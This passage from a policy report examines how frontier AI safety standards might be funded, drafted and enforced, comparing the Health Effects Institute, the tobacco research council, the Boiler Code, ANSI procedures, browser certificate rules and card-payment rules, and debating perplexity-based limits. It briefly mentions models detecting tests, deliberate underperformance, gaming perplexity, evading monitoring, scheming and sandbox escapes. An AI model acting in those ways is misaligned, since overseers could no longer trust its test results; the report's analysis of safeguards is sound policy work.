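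An institute that got half its money from vehicle and engine makers strengthened the case for a regulation that parts of industry were fighting. Its work was credible because the critics had helped fund it and had commented on the plan, and because the analysts had no stake in the result.

The method is slow. More than three years passed between Harvard's request and the report. When federal auditors reviewed the Institute in 1986, six years after its founding, it had completed four projects and had 49 under way, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. An AI developer can replace its best model several times in three years, so a similar institute for AI would have to work much faster or study questions that still matter after a model is replaced.

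The balance also depends on continued government funding. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists the agency's contribution for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million. The agency awarded $15 million for the five years from September 2025, according to the federal grant record on HigherGov, a procurement-data site. The average annual amount fell from $5 million to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation.

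### The tobacco industry's council

In January 1954, after several studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The body they created, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over four decades.

The tobacco industry's research program looked respectable. A board of outside scientists reviewed applications, and most grant holders could publish what they found. Many of them did good work on the biology of cancer and other diseases. But relatively little of the money went to studying whether cigarettes were killing smokers, and the companies cited all this research as a sign that the question was still open.

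The council also ran "special projects", which the companies' lawyers helped select and which bypassed the scientific board's normal review. Some produced expert witnesses who favoured the companies. Freddy Homburger, whose hamsters developed tumours of the larynx after breathing smoke, later testified that people from the council had pressed him not to use the word "cancer" and threatened his funding. The companies agreed to dissolve the council in settlements with US states in 1998. In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had used the council in a long scheme to deceive the public.

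Outside reviewers and a right to publish were therefore not enough. Every tobacco sponsor wanted to avoid the same question, which was probably the most important difference from the Health Effects Institute. One of the Institute's two main sponsors was the regulator, which needed to know whether exhaust killed people, and the car makers could not stop the scientists from studying that question. The Institute also gave sponsors' lawyers no way to pay for studies that the scientists had not chosen. It published a critique and the data with each study, so a sponsor had little to gain by pressuring one researcher.

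The council was also a publicity tool from the beginning, whereas the Institute's ban on policy positions makes it of little use for publicity.

Good rules may not be the only reason the Institute could report honestly. Car makers could accept bad news about exhaust because they could fit better filters. Tobacco companies had no comparable way to make cigarettes safe. AI developers are somewhere in between. They can often respond to a bad result by adding a safeguard, but would find it much harder to accept a result that no safeguard could fix.

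### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to these bodies. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists all six companies as represented on its board. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for managing their risks, and have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release. It must also promise at least three years of financial support. A company can trail the leader and still qualify, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

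Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, which describes itself in *Our mission* as a nonprofit that does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Its board is made up of employees of the member companies, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. The Health Effects Institute's rules would bar all of them from serving on its board.

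Much of the Forum's published work describes and compares what its members already do. Its papers cover how to test models for biological dangers, where to set thresholds, how to secure models and how outside assessors might examine them. This work is useful for developing a standard, but it differs from paying someone to find out whether the members' methods work.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety methods, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside it. The update contains no numbers, so outsiders cannot judge whether members share their worst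 problems or only the ones they can safely admit to. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued in May that companies need clearer frameworks and protections before they will share responsibly. It has since produced a common scale for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

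### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's founders and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay independent researchers. The fund totals $12 million, according to the annual report. In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million. In the second, in November 2025, 11 recipients shared a little over $5.2 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from more than 100 proposals.

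The money has paid for tests and other research. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Nemesys Insights, a research company, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. The second round included work by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, on monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and a Morgan State University study of how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools.

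The Health Effects Institute's rule of publishing everything would not suit AI, as biological tests show. A full set of questions about bacterial weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and a developer could train its model on published questions to get a better score. Nemesys's grant included a review of such hazards before release. But a company can also call a result dangerous as an excuse to withhold it. This would be harder if a committee with no ties to the developers decided what to withhold.

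The fund initially had some distance from its sponsors because a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An organisation whose board consists of the developers' employees now manages grants for research on the developers' products. The Forum describes the selection of the second group as "a rigorous review process". That may well be true, and several of the winners have published unflattering findings about the leading models, but the fund still lost a safeguard when Meridian closed. The grants took about a year from the call for proposals to the announcement.

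In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds of grants and described the rest of the money as reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems. The grants total about $9.2 million, so less than $3 million of the fund's $12 million can remain, even before running costs.

The fund is tiny compared with what its sponsors spend on building AI. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of the whole fund in under eight hours. The hypothetical 0.1% levy on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have raised enough in one year to replace the whole fund, including the philanthropists' share.

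This comparison leaves out the developers' own safety teams, which probably cost far more than the fund. Some of the $6.7 billion will have gone to safety too. But a company that does its research in-house chooses the questions, decides what to publish and keeps the results.

### Whose money should write the specifications?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy made their proposal in July 2026, when the White House was reviewing plans for an industry-financed AI regulator. They compared such a regulator with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose bonds they rated.

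Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work into three parts and paying for each differently. AI companies would not fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the national security expertise of a research institution such as RAND with the civil-rights expertise of a nonprofit such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

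Nguyen and colleagues largely concede that only industry has the money and the talent. They write that expertise has increasingly gathered in private companies and that industry "can fund and staff most of what is missing", but they think it cannot supply a neutral organiser.

Writing specifications costs much less than building tests, so the point about money is weaker than it sounds. Fifty specialists would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 each, a generous allowance for salary and overheads. A government could easily afford that, and a group of foundations probably could. The testing equipment is the expensive part, and the proposal already requires the companies to pay for it.

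Finding people with the right expertise is a harder problem, because most of those with recent experience are employed by developers. Someone who writes a limit for the network test needs to know how many attempts a model should get and which software to give it. Companies could lend engineers who advise but do not vote, much as sponsors do on the fire panels. Even then, a committee that does not understand the subject will tend to accept the visiting expert's suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a separate profession, which is sensible but will take years.

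Tools and specifications are also hard to separate. If developers pay for the practice networks, they may influence how difficult those networks are. A specification that allows a model to enter no more than six of ten networks means little if someone else decides what the ten contain. The specification's writers would need the power to reject a tool and enough technical staff to know when to do so.

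Money from outside the industry is not always neutral either. Two of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic supporters are Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, which a former chief executive of Google co-founded. Their gifts may be public-spirited, but anyone writing a strict rule against industry money would have to decide whether it covers them.

The experience of older bodies only partly supports a complete ban on industry funding. The Health Effects Institute stayed credible with half its money from industry, but it never writes rules. ASHRAE writes rules and accepts company donations, but it has tens of thousands of members and many donors, so no single company can do it much harm by leaving. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, one that disliked a draft could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the budget. Fixing contributions several years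 in advance would weaken that threat, and giving developers no control over the specification writers' salaries would remove it.

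## From research finding to written requirement

Suppose researchers have built the invented network test and found that getting into six of the ten practice networks is a sign of real danger. Someone still has to write a rule specifying how developers should run the test and which result should stop them. In the United States, this is usually the job of a committee that works under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI accredits more than 200 organisations that write standards, but writes none itself. It recognises a document as an American National Standard only if the organisation followed ANSI's procedures.

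### How a committee agrees on a rule

Anyone can propose a standard. An accredited organisation that takes up the proposal announces the project and its scope, so that people can join or object that a standard already exists. Under ANSI's openness requirement, anyone the standard would directly and materially affect may take part, and the organisation cannot require them to become members first or charge fees high enough to keep them out.

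ANSI also requires committees to be balanced. The organisation sorts members by interest, typically into producers, users and everyone else, and a committee writing a safety standard usually counts as balanced if no group holds more than a third of the seats. A committee of 21 could therefore include up to seven people from AI developers, alongside others such as hospital and bank security staff, insurers, academics and government engineers.

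The committee writes a draft and opens it to public comment for 30 to 60 days, depending on how easily the public can get the text. Under ANSI's due process rules, the committee must consider every comment and reply to it. If a security researcher points out that the draft omits the number of attempts the model gets at each network, the committee has to add it or explain why it won't.

Then the members vote. ANSI defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and many organisations require two-thirds of the votes cast. Under that rule, seven developers voting together could not block a draft that the other 14 members supported. The committee has to try to resolve the objections of members who vote no. If it fails, it circulates the objections to all members, who can then change their votes.

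The losers can appeal, first to the organisation and then to ANSI, but only over procedure. ANSI would hear a complaint that the committee ignored a comment, but would not decide whether six networks is the right limit. The organisation has to revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard, normally within five years of publication.

These rules protect outsiders better than anything in the AI companies' pledges, which the companies largely negotiated among themselves or with governments. But ANSI judges balance by counting seats, without considering participants' time or money. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write most of the draft, while a consumer group may struggle to send anyone.

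The procedure is also slow. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which uses a similar one, says a standard usually takes about three years. The National Fire Protection Association takes about two to revise a fire code. AI changes a great deal in that time. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports METR's finding that the length of task AI agents complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long skilled people need for the task. If that pace held for a three-year standards project, the length would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold.

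Fire codes have a faster route for urgent hazards, the Tentative Interim Amendment. After someone proposes a change and the public comments, the technical committee votes on whether the change is technically sound and whether it is an emergency, with a three-quarters vote required on each question. The amendment lasts only until the next edition of the code, when the committee has to consider it again through the full procedure.

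In February 2003, fireworks at a rock concert set light to foam on the walls of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, and the fire killed 100 people. Within six months the association used interim amendments to require sprinklers in new nightclubs and in existing ones that held more than 100 people. An AI standards body could use interim amendments to fix the network test if someone found a way to cheat it. This works only when there is already a standard to amend, and six months may be too long.

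### The Boiler Code

A famous American safety standard grew out of boiler explosions. By one commonly cited count, North America had at least 10,000 of them between 1870 and 1910. One destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905 and killed 58 people. After another explosion in nearby Lynn the following year, Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a board to write detailed rules. Ohio followed in 1911, and manufacturers risked having to build a different boiler for every state.

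That year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write uniform rules. The committee sent a draft to about 2,000 engineers, manufacturers, insurers and others. Many of them objected, and the committee held hearings before finishing the text. ASME adopted the code, known as the 1914 edition, in February 1915.

The committee could write a clear rule because engineers already knew how to calculate the pressure at which a cylinder bursts. The code turned this into a maximum working pressure:

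$$P = \frac{S \times t \times E}{R \times F}$$

Here S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, R the radius of the boiler, and F a safety factor, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plates with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, and a seam 80% as strong as the plate would in theory burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the code limited its working pressure to 147.

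An inspector who measured a boiler would get the same answer as its manufacturer. Nobody could prove that 5 was the right safety factor, and ASME later lowered it to 4 and then to 3.5. But the margin was wide enough that a boiler slightly over the limit was still far from bursting, so the committee did not need to know exactly where the danger began.

The committee also had to address a danger that inspectors could not measure. On many boilers, one edge of the plate overlapped the other at the seam, which left the shell slightly out of round. The shell flexed whenever the pressure changed, and cracks could grow out of sight between the overlapping plates. For larger boilers, the code banned overlapping lengthwise seams and required plates that met edge to edge, with metal straps riveted over the joint.

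Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even though working pressures rose. Better steel, state inspectors and the laws that made the code compulsory all helped, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the code's text.

### Rules on processes, results and designs

The ban on overlapping seams is a design requirement, which tells manufacturers how to build something. The Boiler Code also had a performance requirement, which sets a result and leaves the method open. Each new boiler had to withstand water at one and a half times its working pressure. A process requirement tells a company how to organise its work.

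The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is almost entirely about process. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess risks, choose safeguards, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave one out if it records why. Outside auditors can certify compliance, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

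ISO/IEC 42001 suits both a hospital that buys scheduling software and a company that trains frontier models, and it does not go out of date when models improve. However, each organization sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certified developer could find in the network test that its model gets into nine of the ten networks, record that this falls within its criteria, and release the model while still complying with the standard.

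Developers set limits called capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. One example, from a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. Researchers can test for this ability by asking novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

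This is closer to the water test for boilers, but the wording leaves a lot open. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, two honest companies could disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. An inspector can't tell which of them is right until someone adds a number to the threshold.

A design requirement might allow developers to test a model's hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection. An inspector could check this in an afternoon, and the requirement would have addressed the escapes from test environments that led to the White House accord. But it would also forbid other arrangements that might be just as safe, as well as some useful tests that need the internet.

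ASME's Boiler Code set limits where engineers could measure strength and prescribed the design where they could not see the cracks. A frontier AI standard could do both, and use process requirements for risks that nobody can yet measure or design away. But companies accept process requirements most easily, so the standard is in danger of containing little else.

### AI standards under way

The main American attempt began in June 2026 at the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an ANSI-accredited organisation. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for the distinctive risks of the most advanced models, such as new cyber and biological threats.

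The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, was due to moderate a session on the subject at ANSI's summit in July. The standard's title, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, suggests another process standard, although the committee could still add limits. ANSI gave no publication date, but if the work takes the usual two to three years, the standard will appear in 2028 or 2029.

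Europe started earlier and has already missed its deadlines. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards by April 2025 on ten topics in the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to let small groups of experts finish the delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on any draft that had passed an earlier vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

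The delay in the standards also delayed the law. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without the standards that were supposed to explain how. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has now postponed those requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

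Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, and the Commission chose a quicker method for them. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Hundreds of participants commented on it but did not vote. A small group with authority over the text can evidently work faster than a consensus committee, but people who disagree have fewer ways to block the text.

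### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen:

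$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, and call it log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.

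OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, according to KIberblick. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki reported that solutions to long-open mathematics problems began to appear one after another once OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76. He expects more abilities that change the field at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which.

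Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. They would then set the next limit.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer passes each one. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman linked perplexity to the White House accord, in which, he said, the labs had agreed to establish standards and best practices.

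Their essay did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh for a first proposal, but the proposal does not yet limit anyone because it does not include a number.

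The number would also have to come quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years, long enough to write a standard. At the recent rate, it would take less than five months.

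Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. His main objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

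The figures support him. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on pretraining loss set between those two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

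*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a Don't Worry About the Vase blog post that largely welcomed the proposal, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But most users would have been able to tell the two models apart.

Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

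A subtler trick would also work. In the four-token example, if the model gave the last token a probability of one in a million instead of 1/4, its perplexity would rise from 4 to about 89, even though its other predictions were as good as before.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude cheating by reading the training code and data, and by giving the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They are less sure about borderline cases. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to stop training its models purely to predict the next token, and the models' perplexity would then mean something different.

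A limit could also change what companies work on. Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The choice of measure also affects competitors unequally, because a cap on pretraining would least restrict a company that gets most of its improvement from later training.

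These objections don't show that a cap would be useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download and estimated that capabilities at a constant perplexity still improved about half as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into later training.

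Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its faults, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep finding better training methods under the cap and use them all at once when it ended. They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too, although checking what researchers have discovered is much harder than checking a model's score.

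Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and no one has yet proposed a limit for any of them that an inspector could apply.

### When a finding can support a penalty

A company that faces a fine will dispute the measurement, so someone else has to be able to repeat it. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's perplexity figures because the test text is OpenAI's private code. OpenAI also concedes that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact.

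Comparing companies is even harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If another model divided the four-token text into two tokens but gave it the same total probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. Measuring per character would fix this problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a common test set. The set would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train on it or deliberately do badly on it.

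Chance also makes the network test's results hard to repeat. Suppose the rule stops any model that gets into six or more of ten networks, and a certain model gets into 70% of such networks on average. If the attempts are independent, the model will still pass a single test about 15% of the time. A developer that is allowed to run the test three times and report the best result has a 39% chance of a pass. With a hundred networks and a limit of 60, the chance of passing a single test falls to about 1%. A rule with a penalty would therefore need to use far more than ten networks and require developers to report every run.

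A finding also has to support a specific threshold that stays meaningful as the technology changes. For example, a rule that took effect when a model scored 95% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once a standard measure of AI ability, would never apply to anyone. About 6.5% of the exam's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

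Thresholds based on computing power have a different weakness, because companies learn to train capable models with less of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so it could miss some of these models, depending on how regulators count the later stages of training.

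The threshold doesn't have to mark the exact point of danger, as the boiler committee's safety factor shows. But that committee knew roughly where the danger began and could set its limit well below that point. Nobody knows what a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 will be able to do, so a committee cannot say whether a limit of 0.72 leaves a wide margin or none.

Finally, companies must not be able to improve a test result without improving safety. A boiler maker could not easily make weak steel pass a strength test, but an AI developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Giving auditors access to the training data would make it riskier for a company to train a model this way.

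On these criteria, perplexity does not yet justify fining a developer for crossing a limit. It could already support a milder rule that requires developers to respond to a large fall in perplexity by notifying an outside body and running more direct tests before using the model. A false alarm would then lead to a few weeks of testing instead of a fine. A standards body could also penalise conduct that is easier to prove than danger, such as failing to run a required test or hiding the result.

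## Rules enforced by contract and market access

Suppose a standards body adopts the invented network test, with a hundred practice networks and a limit of 60. Developers can still ignore it. Without a statute, the two main ways to make them comply are a contract that penalizes a breach and a company between them and their customers that refuses to deal with anyone who breaks the rule.

### Website certificates

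When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is the genuine one at that address. A spy with a false certificate can pose as the bank and read whatever its customers type. Browsers accept certificates from every authority on a built-in list, so one careless authority endangers all websites, including those that buy their certificates elsewhere.

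Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. But the Forum cannot punish anyone. DigiCert, a large authority, points out that the browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every authority that Chrome trusts to follow the Forum's rules, adds some stricter ones, and lets Google remove an authority that does not comply.

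In June 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated the attack in *Black Tulip*. They found that the hacker had taken over all eight servers that managed certificates, and they identified 531 false certificates. Someone used one of these, for google.com, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the browser makers. The google.com certificate became public only on 28 August.

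Within a week Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar from its list. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not reported the false certificates, nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Comodo, another authority, had issued false certificates earlier that year but reported them at once, and Mozilla kept it on the list. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state, at the government's request, but ended the exemption after the government audited the company and changed its mind. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

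One reader complained under Mozilla's announcement that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list and that users who disagreed could switch browsers. Both points were true, but DigiNotar had no business without the browsers and nobody to appeal to.

Symantec was too big to remove overnight, because its brands had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in early 2015. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum reported some suspicious Symantec certificates. Symantec initially said 127 were faulty. After further questions, Google put the number at 30,000 or more, because Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Symantec called the larger figure exaggerated. Google based its case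 on this poor supervision rather than on an attack like the one in Iran.

After months of public argument, Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject the oldest certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October. Symantec could have stayed in the business by letting another company issue certificates while it rebuilt its systems. Instead, it sold the business to DigiCert for about $950 million and a roughly 30% stake in DigiCert (Symantec, 2017).

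Google had launched its own certificate authority the same month the scandal broke, so it was punishing a competitor. But Symantec's failures were on public record, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal as a joint effort across browsers, which makes it less likely that Google was simply protecting its own business.

In March 2024, Entrust learned that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. No hacker was involved and the error posed no obvious danger, but the rules required Entrust to cancel the certificates within five days. Entrust argued that the omission was harmless, went on issuing faulty certificates for a while and proposed changing the rule. By 1 May it had cancelled only 55% of the certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024).

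Mozilla demanded a public report from Entrust. Volunteers on its mailing list compared the report with promises Entrust had made after a similar episode in 2020, and found that the company had broken several and was now repeating some of them. In June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of failures and announced that Chrome would reject any certificate Entrust issued after 31 October, a date Google later moved to 11 November. Apple and Mozilla chose cut-off dates later in November. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called Google's decision disappointing but said he understood what had led to it. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

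An authority that takes months to cancel harmless certificates may be just as slow to cancel dangerous ones. Browser makers cannot wait for an attack to find out, so they have reason to respond this severely even to a missing link.

The penalty has become easier to use. When browsers dropped DigiNotar, they disrupted Dutch government websites, but Entrust's customers could keep their existing certificates until they expired and buy the next ones elsewhere. This is possible partly because since 2018 Chrome has required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, which show when each was issued and let anyone search for mistakes. Google cut off two more authorities in 2025, and in July 2026 it notified the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional, which accepted a cut-off at the end of September, according to Bugzilla (2026).

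Browser makers can also get their way when they lose a vote. A Forum rule needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months, so that faulty certificates would expire sooner. *Ballot SC022v2* (CA/Browser Forum, 2019) records that the proposal failed because the authorities voted 20 to 11 against it, although all seven browser makers and other software companies voted yes. Apple then announced that its software would reject longer-lived certificates from September 2020. *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year* (Goodwin, 2020) reports that the Forum adopted Apple's limit in July 2020. When Apple proposed a 47-day limit in 2025, nobody voted against it. Automatic renewal had made short lifetimes less of a burden by then, but the authorities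 had also learned that browser makers could impose a limit despite their veto.

### Payment cards

Shops that accept cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. A council founded by five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, maintains the standard. The networks enforce it through a chain of contracts.

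Ropes & Gray's *New York Supreme Court Rules That Merchant Lacks Standing to Sue MasterCard* (2016) describes rules enforced through a chain of contracts. Jetro, a wholesaler, promised its bank, PNC, that it would follow Mastercard's rules and repay PNC for any penalties. PNC had its own contract with Mastercard. Mastercard could therefore penalise PNC for Jetro's security failures, and PNC could collect the money from Jetro. A New York court ruled that Jetro could not sue Mastercard, with which it had no contract.

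Larger merchants face closer checks. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year needs an annual on-site assessment, usually by a council-approved outside assessor. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and many also need a quarterly network scan. After a breach, Visa can hold a small merchant to the same requirements as the largest ones.

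The fines for breaking the rules can be much smaller than the charges that follow an attack. After hackers attacked the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa fined Genesco's two banks $5,000 each and charged them another $13.3 million for fraud and other costs, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Visa Over Card Security Fine*. The banks took the money from Genesco's accounts. Genesco sued Visa, arguing that it had followed the standard all along and that there was no evidence of stolen data.

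Enforcement can also fail when a contract doesn't clearly pass on liability. Spec's, a Texas liquor retailer, was not complying with the standard when hackers got into its network. Its payment processor withheld $6.2 million to cover the penalties, but Spec's won in court, as Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* reports. The processor had to bear the loss because their contract did not clearly make Spec's responsible for losses of this kind.

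Even with this money at stake, many companies do not keep to the standard. According to Security Management's *Payment Problems*, the telecoms company Verizon found that 55.4% of the organisations it studied complied fully in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. These figures overstate the problem, because a company that misses one requirement doesn't count as fully compliant. But they also show that passing an annual assessment does not keep a company compliant for the rest of the year. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and hackers stole 40 million card numbers from it that November and December.

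It is hard to tell how many thefts the standard has prevented. After a theft, investigators search the victim's systems for violations and will usually find some, so a high rate of violations among victims proves little. The evidence is better for a simpler contract rule. In October 2015, the American card networks made shops without chip readers pay for fraud with counterfeit cards, which banks had previously covered. The rule required no inspections of shops, and Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had installed the readers. However, some criminals moved to online fraud, where a chip doesn't help.

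### Made-to-order DNA

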